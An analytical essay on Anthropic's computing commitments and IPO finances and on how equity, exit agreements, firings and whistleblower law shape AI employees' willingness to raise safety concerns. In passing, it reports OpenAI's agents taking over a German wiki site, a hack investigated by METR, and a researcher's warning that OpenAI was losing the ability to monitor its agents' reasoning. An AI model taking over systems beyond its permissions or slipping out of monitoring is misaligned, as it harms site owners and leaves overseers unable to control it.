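A computing supplier that is hard to replace can demand more than an ordinary shareholder can. Suppose a cloud company told Anthropic that no spare chips would be available next year unless Anthropic stopped publishing test results that embarrassed the whole industry. Anthropic would struggle to find the capacity elsewhere. Its long-term contracts would protect the computing it has already ordered, so the threat would mainly affect future orders.

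Cloud companies have reportedly already refused to supply all the capacity Anthropic needed, though for competitive reasons. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says they increasingly see Anthropic as a rival.

The suppliers would also hurt themselves by cutting Anthropic off. Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for about half of the roughly $2 trillion order backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic, and revaluing it produced about $16.8 billion of Amazon's pre-tax income in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years*. In the second quarter, Amazon marked the stake up by another $50.5 billion. Amazon therefore has a strong reason not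 to ruin Anthropic, but it also has an obvious interest in keeping alarming news from lowering Anthropic's valuation.

### Why reports range from $450 billion to $900 billion

Anthropic left its total computing commitments blank in its first public S-1. MarketWatch made its own estimate, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, which warns that the various totals are not interchangeable. Fortune's figure, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, includes capacity that Anthropic expects to take later. Anthropic added the missing total on 2 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), and raised it slightly eight days later, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO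 Journey* (2026).

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements lasting seven to ten years | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz |
| $518 billion | Agreements with six partners, including equipment leases through Broadcom | Reuters |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity due from 2028 to 2031 | UA.News |
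| Up to $807 billion | Firm commitments and possible spending, added together | IBTimes UK |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the filing of 2 November | Infobae |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the filing of 10 November | Observer |

The $518 billion consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for leases through Broadcom, $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The first four come to about 80% of the total, which matches the share that Reuters says Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay regardless of use. Adding the Broadcom leases to the Journal's $450 billion gives the "over $600 billion" that Asianet Newsable reports.

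Even the November totals need adjusting. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or can be terminated, which leaves about $682 billion that is harder to escape. The total also excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects from 2028. Including them would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic's annual payments are a better guide to whether it can afford a delay than any of these totals. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so these payments alone would absorb all its revenue if growth stopped. Infobae's figures show about $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030, which implies that payments will rise to an average of roughly $116 billion a year after September 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most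 of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals alone will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered.

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private share sale raised about $117 billion more before fees. Together, that roughly $250 billion would cover three and a half years of payments at next year's rate, or a little over two years at the later rate, even if the company had no revenue.

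### What a delayed release would cost

Suppose Anthropic finds that a model almost ready for release sometimes deceives its users, and wants six months to fix it. Assume that revenue starts at $17 billion and would grow 30% a quarter with the new model or 5% without it. These growth rates are invented, but the computing payments come from the November filing and are assumed to be spread evenly over the year.

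| Over six months | On time | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | $22.1 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $28.7 billion | $18.7 billion |
| Total revenue | $50.8 billion | $36.6 billion |
| Computing payments | $35.4 billion | $35.4 billion |
| Left for everything else | $15.4 billion | $1.2 billion |

The delay costs $14.2 billion in revenue and leaves almost nothing to pay staff, sales partners and other bills. Anthropic would have to draw on its cash, though $14.2 billion is less than 6% of it. The loss continues after the release because growth resumes from a lower base. If revenue grew by 30% a quarter for another six months with or without the delay, the lost revenue over the whole year would reach about $44 billion.

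Some of the actual costs might be smaller. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it might sell some of the idle capacity to people using its older models. It can also cancel its agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice from March. Anthropic has to pay for the machines anyway, so running more safety tests on them costs little additional cash, though the tests displace research or sales.

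Ordering too little computing is also expensive. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. A cautious company therefore cannot just avoid long contracts to stay free to delay.

The export restrictions of June 2026 created a small natural experiment in delaying a release. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after releasing them, and they stayed unavailable for 18 days. Revenue still rose by about 45% in the following quarter. It might have risen faster without the interruption, and 18 days is much shorter than six months, but the interruption did not ruin the business.

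Fixed costs affect a company's decision to release a model more directly than they affect what it says about the model, but they can still influence what it says after the release. A company that has released a model on time despite an unresolved concern has a reason to describe the concern mildly, since a blunt description would lead readers to ask why it didn't wait.

### Why some investors would accept a delay

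A disaster that people survive would cost investors far more than a delayed model. With Anthropic worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, an investor who counts only the $14.2 billion of lost revenue should accept the six-month delay if it lowers the chance of a disaster that destroys the company by about one percentage point. Counting the whole year's $44 billion raises the required reduction to about three points. One delay would have to reduce the risk a lot to meet either threshold, so a purely financial investor would support a long delay only when the danger was fairly serious.

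A lender earning 9% gains nothing extra if Anthropic doubles in value but may lose most of its money if the company collapses, so it should worry more than a shareholder would about a catastrophic lawsuit. It would also dislike a delay long enough to threaten the next payment.

Investors that own parts of several AI companies may care less which one is ahead. Amazon owns about 9% of Anthropic and bought a little under 2% of OpenAI with its first $15 billion. If a delay moved $100 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would lose about $9 billion on its Anthropic stake and recover nearly $2 billion on its OpenAI stake. Microsoft, which GeekWire describes as OpenAI's largest existing investor, might gain overall from the same shift. Both investors would suffer if an accident at one AI company led to strict rules for all of them.

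Amazon and Google can't use their non-voting shares in Anthropic to oppose a delay, but they still control its future computing supply. Anthropic's cash probably protects it more than their lack of votes does, since a company that can pay its bills for two years can refuse a bad offer.

### Political spending on disclosure laws

Investors have also tried to influence what the law requires AI companies to disclose. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. The governor vetoed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, which owns OpenAI shares, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later became founding backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments.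 Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

This is the best-documented case of AI investors spending money against people who write disclosure laws, but it doesn't show that the investors wanted to hide anything. Leading the Future says it wants one national policy instead of different rules in each state. SB 1047 would also have made developers liable for some harms. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many small AI companies and may have feared that rules for large developers would eventually apply to them.

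Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which is on the other side of this dispute. It made the gift in the year of its listing, while it depended on Amazon and Google for computing, and its investors did not stop it.

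## Whether share ownership keeps employees silent

From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to strip departing employees of equity they had already earned unless they signed a release with a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. No investor is known to have asked a frontier AI company to keep quiet about risk.

Shares can also keep employees quiet without any such contract, because everyone who owns them loses money when bad news lowers the price. A company can end the pressure from contracts by rewriting them, but this incentive lasts as long as it pays people in shares.

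### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put at risk nearly $2 million of vested equity, about 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

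The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement's terms on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). In the passage that Willison reproduces, she writes that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Former colleagues who had signed it therefore could not explain their silence.

A follow-up article by Vox, based on leaked documents, reports that a separation letter gave departing OpenAI employees 60 days to sign or lose their vested units, the company's version of shares. In two cases the papers to be signed expired after seven days, and OpenAI pushed back when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. One man got legal advice and declined to sign. OpenAI then sent him new papers that threatened to bar anyone who did not sign from ever taking part in a tender offer, the main way to turn units into money. By barring him, OpenAI could make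 his units nearly useless to him for years and still say truthfully that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

OpenAI also had wide discretion over everyone else's sales. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) describes three tiers of seller. Current staff sold first. Former staff typically sold months later, and in at least two offers they could sell no more than $2 million, compared with $10 million for current staff. People who had joined competitors had to arrange separate deals with OpenAI or buyers it had approved. OpenAI said this was to keep sensitive information from rivals, since the law required it to give every seller in an offer the same disclosures. Another clause let the company buy out former employees at "fair market value", which worried those who had reported that value to the tax authorities as zero when they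 received their units. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at that price.

OpenAI retreated quickly once the terms were public. On 18 May Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to cancel equity. Vox then published the documents that set up OpenAI's equity holding company. They contained similar powers, and Altman had signed them in April 2023. Not having read them closely would be a poor defence for a chief executive whose staff had most of their wealth in the arrangement. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units or enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. In June it gave former staff the same sales limits as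 current staff and dropped the forced buyouts, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*.

According to Whistleblower Network News, whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July that OpenAI's agreements broke several federal laws by making no exception for reports to the agency. Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had granted it. The SEC does not normally say whether it is investigating such a complaint.

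OpenAI's retreat is a rough test of whether share ownership alone keeps employees silent, because the company withdrew the threat but let people keep their shares. Seven former and four current OpenAI employees signed the *Right to Warn* letter less than two weeks after the memo, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous channels for concerns, and not punish people who go public after those channels fail. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission, according to Fortune (2025).

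Many of these people probably still owned part of OpenAI, so the contracts seem to have prevented some criticism that share ownership alone did not. The evidence is only suggestive, because the scandal gave people a new reason to speak, and Kokotajlo had spoken before the rules changed. Many others stayed quiet. The online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff and asked them to confirm that they were free to talk, since those still bound could not say so.

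### The rules now

All three companies have changed since 2024, and none publishes a full set of its exit terms.

| Company | Criticism after leaving | Vested shares | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No non-disparagement clause in standard exit papers since May 2024; mutual agreements still apply | Promises never to cancel them; former staff have equal sales limits, but current staff come first if a tender offer has too few buyers | Whether OpenAI deleted every clause that let it cancel equity or block sales, and what terms have applied since its 2025 restructuring |
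| Anthropic | Said in 2024 that it was removing such terms from severance agreements and some contracts outside the US | Says it has never made them depend on silence | The terms of individual settlements |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | No public policy | In 2024 SpaceX could buy back vested shares within six months of a departure, and bar people from tender offers for "dishonesty" or breaking written policies | Whether these terms ever covered xAI's staff, and whether they survived the June 2026 listing |

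TechCrunch saw documents containing the SpaceX terms, and its sources said the terms had a chilling effect on staff. OpenAI held a tender offer under its new rules in December 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the rules were loose enough that Dario Amodei, who was running OpenAI's main rival, might have been able to sell any OpenAI shares he still owned.

A company loses much of its control over employees' share sales when it lists. Once the lock-up ends, former Anthropic and SpaceX employees can sell their shares on the stock exchange, so being barred from a tender offer no longer matters. Former OpenAI employees will depend on the company's goodwill to sell theirs until it lists.

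A non-disparagement agreement can be frightening even when no shares are involved. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive. A British member of parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging Meta. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

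### What research on stock options found

The best-known study of how equity affects whistleblowing concerns accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal asked whether companies that misstate their accounts give more stock options to ordinary staff. According to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*, they examined 784 cases at 663 US companies whose shareholders sued them between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with similar ones that nobody had accused, and with the same companies in other years.

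CFO reports that from the start of the misreporting until its discovery, the accused companies granted ordinary staff options worth an average of 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. Accused companies that avoided a whistleblower granted 2.44% while the misreporting lasted, 78% more than the 1.37% granted by those that an employee exposed. Fortune (2017) adds that grants fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped. It gives a smaller gap of 14% between accused and other companies, probably because that figure adjusts for other differences between them.

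The proposed explanation is that fraud raises the share price and options are valuable only while the price is high, so an employee with many options loses money by exposing the fraud. Managers who understand this might grant options to discourage employees from reporting it.

Richard Sloan, an accounting scholar, replied in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* that the evidence was "largely circumstantial" and in some ways puzzling. A company whose shares are overpriced has an ordinary reason to pay staff in options, since they look generous and cost no cash. Fast-growing companies may both hire heavily and exaggerate their results. In either case, options and fraud would rise together even if no one was trying to silence staff. The sample also omits frauds that never led to a lawsuit, where silence was most effective.

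Later research has used experiments that ask people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out two opposing predictions. Employees who will own shares for many years should want fraud stopped before it grows and destroys the company, while those who can sell soon should prefer that it stay hidden until they do. In line with the second prediction, the paper cites a 2018 experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman, which found that stock without restrictions on its sale made whistleblowing less likely. If that carries over to AI companies, staff should be least likely to speak up just before they can sell. But what people say in an experiment may differ from what they do when their own job and income are at risk.

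Options at Anthropic also differ from most of those in the 2016 study. If an employee has the right to buy a share at $50 and it trades at $60, a 20% fall to $48 would leave no profit from exercising the option. The average Anthropic option has an exercise price of $2.89, so a 20% fall from the $83 offer price would cut the gain by only about 21%. Anthropic's staff therefore have less reason to fear a fall, per dollar at stake, than a typical option holder does, but they have far more dollars at stake.

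### Losing the job costs more than a lower share price

Suppose an Anthropic engineer has 10,000 vested shares and 20,000 unvested RSUs, and knows about a safety failure that would take 2% off the share price if revealed. At $83 a share, the news would cost her about $50,000 on paper. If the company fired her for revealing it, she would lose her salary and $1.66 million in unvested units, more than 30 times what she would lose from the fall in price.

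Fear of losing a job can silence people who own hardly any shares. AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016) reports that Shivaram Rajgopal, who co-wrote the 2016 study, said all 5,300 employees involved in a scandal at Wells Fargo had kept silent for fear of losing their jobs.

The engineer might also think about her colleagues. By NPR's estimate, Anthropic's employees together held $232 billion of shares, so a 2% fall in the share price would cost them about $4.6 billion. Most people would find it uncomfortable to work with their colleagues after that, even if they kept their jobs.

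### Employees who spoke while they held shares

Some employees still raise alarms in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before any of his shares had vested, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

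Hubinger's shareholding is not public, but a senior employee would normally have a large one, and he posted his statement less than seven weeks before Anthropic published its S-1. The statement is strong evidence that owning shares does not silence everyone. It is weaker evidence that shareholding employees will disclose company secrets, because he was describing a danger that Amodei also talks about, and a warning about extinction need not lower the share price. The admission that Anthropic was not on track was more likely to lower the price, because it concerned the company's own work.

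Many more employees have signed a milder open letter. In July, over 1,200 people at frontier AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier company staff. Signing was fairly safe because the letter accused no employer of anything, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

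Employees who speak publicly are a poor sample of those who know of a problem. Suppose that 1,000 employees know of a serious problem. Half have large shareholdings, and 2% of them speak out. The other half have small shareholdings, and 6% of them speak out. The public hears from 40 people, 10 of whom have large holdings. A reporter could interview all 10 and conclude that shares do not keep anyone quiet, although in this example large holdings cut the chance of speaking by two thirds. The reporter would also need to know about the 960 who said nothing to see the effect.

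Critics who have left are the people who disagreed most strongly, could afford to go, or already had another job. Their complaints may be correct, but they cannot show what a typical employee thinks. An employee who stays quiet may simply believe that the company is handling the risks well.

OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site in 2026, and the company reportedly knew for months before outside researchers made it public (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Some employees must have known too, but none is known to have told the public. Their shares could explain this silence, but so could confidentiality agreements, loyalty, or a belief that the company would announce the incident soon. An anonymous staff survey that also asked when employees' shares vest would do more to separate these explanations than further public statements would.

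### OpenAI's October dismissals

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026 had all been outspoken while they worked there. Mikita Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans. Tomek Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Mowshowitz collects these posts, along with Wang's, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

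The researchers believe OpenAI's stated grounds for firing them were a pretext. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replies that "talking to METR was my job". He thinks OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. In their joint letter, the researchers add that he took care to remove sensitive details from what he sent, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

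Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the letter says she told an executive when she opened a sensitive email by accident. It also says that board members and senior executives knew about the researchers' contacts with outside groups.

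OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, KJZZ reports. The company described a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in their letter and said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing of three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It has not said what the breach was. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could reasonably want to protect.

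Outsiders cannot settle the dispute between OpenAI and the three researchers it fired. The researchers have given more detail, and OpenAI's record with departing staff gives outsiders little reason to trust its account. But an employer has legal and ethical reasons not to publish its case against people it has fired, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. OpenAI says it "strongly" agrees with the recommendations in their letter, such as keeping outside auditors inside the company, but Mowshowitz points out that it would say so whether or not it meant it.

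Neither side has said publicly what happened to the researchers' equity. Under the usual terms, they would lose whatever had not vested. OpenAI promised in 2024 never to cancel vested equity, which should protect the rest. But the 2023 documents that Vox obtained let the company reduce a fired employee's vested holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". It is not publicly known whether OpenAI removed that clause or replaced the documents when it restructured.

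Owning equity had not kept these three quiet. Whatever OpenAI's real reasons were, their former colleagues may now be more careful because they have seen three prominent critics leave without a public explanation. The researchers wrote that some colleagues had already become afraid to speak.

xAI faces a similar accusation in court. Devin Kim, an engineer, says the company fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety concerns about its Grok chatbot to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) shows that he sued on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. No court has yet tested his account.

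### What whistleblower law protects

Kim relies mainly on a California law that forbids employers to punish staff for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, says such protection covers reports to the government or within the company. It does not cover reports to the press or to private groups such as METR, and he thinks it probably shouldn't. But AI companies are inviting in outside evaluators, and the employees who deal with them have no legal protection if the company later decides they said too much.

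The larger gap in the law concerns conduct that is dangerous but legal. No US statute forbids a company from training a model that its own researchers doubt they can control, so a researcher who reports such training may not be reporting a violation.

| Rule | Who may receive the report | Lawful but dangerous conduct | Former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011 | The SEC | Not covered, unless the company may also have broken securities law, for example by misleading investors | Covered |
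| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority to act | Covered if it poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe | Doubtful for reports made after leaving, because the law speaks only of employees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Federal regulators, Congress, and people in the company with authority to act | Covered if the company fails to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Covered in the bill as introduced |

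Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It also applies to private companies, so OpenAI's 2024 paperwork could violate it. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, for exit agreements that required staff to give up whistleblower rewards. The fine was $225,000, which would be a negligible amount for a frontier AI company.

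SB 53 comes closest to what the *Right to Warn* signatories wanted. It bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A payments engineer who found a problem would have to rely on the older California law.

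Korbak might have a claim under SB 53 if he is right about why OpenAI fired him. The law protects warnings to managers, which he says he gave for months, but it would not protect his conversations with METR. He would need to show that he reasonably believed the loss of monitoring created a specific danger of catastrophe, and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove it would have fired him anyway.

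The federal bill would extend similar protection to AI workers and stop employers from making them waive it. It had six co-sponsors from both parties, according to Longterm Wiki, but Congress has not passed it. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. This lobbying is hard to reconcile with the companies' public support for openness, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since published or updated their whistleblower policies.

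Going public also gives legal protection to staff who report suspected securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against them, even if they tell only a supervisor. Anthropic's and SpaceX's staff gained that protection in 2026, and OpenAI's will when it lists. The act now protects, for example, an Anthropic employee who tells a manager she thinks a risk factor uses "could" for something that has already happened.

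These laws punish retaliation, but they don't compensate an honest employee whose shares fall. The SEC's reward programme can offset that loss, because it pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A case the size of Facebook's $100 million settlement could bring $10 million or more, which for most employees would far outweigh a 2% fall in the share price. But the programme pays only when the company has broken securities law, so someone who reports a danger the company has honestly disclosed would get nothing.

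## What vesting and lock-up rules cost people who leave before a listing

People who leave an AI company give up their unvested shares, even if they leave to warn the public. How much money they lose depends mainly on when they leave. Other rules determine when they can sell the shares they keep, and the price may fall while they wait.

### A grant of 40,000 shares

Imagine a researcher with 40,000 Anthropic RSUs that vest over 48 months, with a cliff at six months. She earns about 833 units a month, and the first 5,000 vest together at the cliff. At the $83 offer price, this is what she keeps and loses:

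| When she leaves | Units she keeps | Units she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 0 | 40,000 ($3.32 million) |
| Month 6, just after the cliff | 5,000 ($415,000) | 35,000 ($2.905 million) |
| Month 18 | 15,000 ($1.245 million) | 25,000 ($2.075 million) |
| Month 48 | 40,000 ($3.32 million) | 0 |

A researcher who stays from month four to month six gains $415,000, compared with about $138,000 for any two months after that. If she develops serious doubts in her fourth month, she has a good financial reason to keep them to herself until the sixth.

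The last column overstates what she loses by leaving, because unvested units are pay for work she has not done yet, and another employer would pay her too. But another employer is unlikely to replace the gain from the rise in the share price. Anthropic's shares were worth about $5.61 in spring 2025, adjusted for a later split, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie*. If she joined then, her whole grant was worth $224,400. A rival that matched the original offer would replace about $140,000 of the value of the 25,000 units she gives up by leaving in month 18, and she would lose the other $1.93 million.

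The gap is wider for people who joined earlier. Someone awarded options on $1 million of Anthropic stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once it vests, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. Andrew Benson, who runs the share marketplace Hill.com, told CNN that few people had left Anthropic and that the prospect of missing out on this money had certainly deterred people from leaving (Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*). Benson sells data on these shares and has no special insight into why people stay, but the size of the gains supports his explanation. A rising share price can keep people at a company even if their contracts contain no threatening clause.

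Most of Anthropic's staff are still early in their vesting schedules. The company had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% of them joined in between. On a four-year schedule, none of them could have earned more than about half of their first grant by the listing. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports Hill.com's estimate that 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million each, but this probably includes a lot of stock that they would lose by leaving. That would help explain why Sacra, which counted only vested equity, estimated about 2,800 millionaires.

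Leaving also costs charities money. Anthropic matches pledges of up to a quarter of vested shares from staff hired after 17 May 2024, so the researcher's 25,000 lost units could have brought charities as many as 6,250 matching shares, worth about $519,000. An employee who took the job partly to give money away may care more about that loss than about her own.

### Turning vested equity into money

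Someone who leaves after the cliff can still end up with nothing. Most of Anthropic's RSUs required a listing as well as service to vest. At companies with this kind of RSU, people who leave usually keep the units they have earned through service, but these often expire if the company takes too long to list. They therefore want the company to list before their units expire, and at a good price.

Options can force a decision much earlier. Many startups give people 90 days after leaving to exercise their vested options, partly because US tax law ends the favourable treatment of one common type after three months. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91. Someone leaving in April 2026 with 15,000 vested options at that price would have needed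 $43,650 to buy the shares.

She would also have owed another $155,000 in tax if the tax authorities had valued the shares at that month's tender price of $25.91, which would have made her taxable gain about $345,000, and her combined rate was 45%. In total, she would have needed almost $200,000 in cash for shares she could not yet sell. If she didn't have it and faced a 90-day deadline to exercise, she would have lost shares worth $1.245 million at the November offer price. Some companies give leavers several years to exercise, which removes most of this problem.

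People who leave can lose shares they already own if the company has the right to repurchase them. SpaceX's 2024 terms let it buy back vested shares within six months of a departure. If a company with such a right bought back 15,000 shares at $25.91 and then listed at $83, the former employee would miss out on about $856,000.

Anthropic has let some former employees sell shares early. In 2025 it offered to buy up to 20% of the shares held by current and former staff with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price was the same as in the March 2025 funding round, about $5.61 a share after the split. Someone who sold the full $2 million gave up about 356,000 shares, which would have been worth $29.6 million at the listing.

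People who sold missed out on later gains, but they got $2 million that they would keep even if they later disagreed with Anthropic. An employee with that much money can afford to quit, or to say something that might get her fired. Regular tender offers that include former staff on equal terms therefore seem one of the simplest ways to make employees more independent before a listing.

Selling privately is harder. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that unapproved sales were void, but Axios notes that under Delaware law, a restriction added after someone acquired their shares binds them only if they agree to it. Some early leavers may therefore have been free to sell. Axios also expected Anthropic to do little to enforce the rule, since a legal fight could have delayed its IPO. But few buyers would pay full price for shares that the company might refuse to recognise.

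### When Anthropic's shareholders can sell

Anthropic's lock-up has 23 release dates. Some depend on when the company publishes its results, and the prospectus date, 18 November 2026, determines the rest.

| Date | Most shares released | Who can sell |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Directors and officers other than founders, and current and former staff and consultants, up to 10% of their holdings |
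| 15 December and 5 January | 303 million each time | Other holders with less than 0.5% of the company |
| 19 January and 2 February | 353 million each time | Probably the same group |
| Second trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | Staff, up to another 35%, and some other holders |
| Five dates in the ten weeks after that | 474 million each time | Probably larger investors |
| Second trading day after first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | 3.0 billion | Founders, up to 29%, and probably staff with the rest of their shares |
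| Ten dates after the first- and second-quarter results | 449 million to 562 million each time | Probably larger investors |
| Second trading day after third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | 1.9 billion | Founders and any other holders still locked up |

Press accounts give slightly different amounts because they used different versions of the prospectus. Financial Express used the preliminary version, in which Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares. It lists 316 million shares on the first day, then 299 million twice and 349 million twice. For the dates up to February, the table uses the figures that *Anthropic Aktie* published after the pricing. The two sources' totals for those five dates differ by only 15 million shares out of 1.6 billion.

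A more important disagreement is over who can sell in December and January. Financial Express puts the first five dates in a single window for staff and some other shareholders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) gives staff the first date and "other restricted shares" the next four. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* says the December release is for holders with less than 0.5% of the company.

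The numbers support the second reading. If 315 million shares are 10% of what the staff group holds, the group has about 3.15 billion shares. Another 35% would be 1.1 billion, which fits within the 1.7 billion due after the annual results. Staff who sold 10% in November must therefore wait until early 2027 for their next chance to sell. Mint says that chance comes after the "first quarterly results", which is the same announcement, because the annual results will be Anthropic's first as a listed company.

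Gulf News also estimates that about 22% of the locked shares could be free by early May. This estimate seems to omit the five releases in the ten weeks after the annual results. Adding them brings the figure to about 37% of all the shares in the schedule.

The founders' year-long lock-up began only after they had sold some shares. Existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026). An equal split among the seven founders would be almost 3.4 million shares each, worth $280 million at the offer price, which matches what each founder reportedly sold. The founders therefore seem to have been the only existing shareholders who sold in the offering. The $280 million is a small part of a $20 billion stake, but it is more than enough to make anyone financially independent.

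### Preset sale plans, and who has to use them

After the two early windows, most Anthropic employees can sell only through a 10b5-1 plan. They can set one up during a five-day trading window around each quarterly report, according to Mint, and many must then wait 60 days before their first sale. An employee who sets up a plan in mid-May 2027 could have to wait until mid-July to sell.

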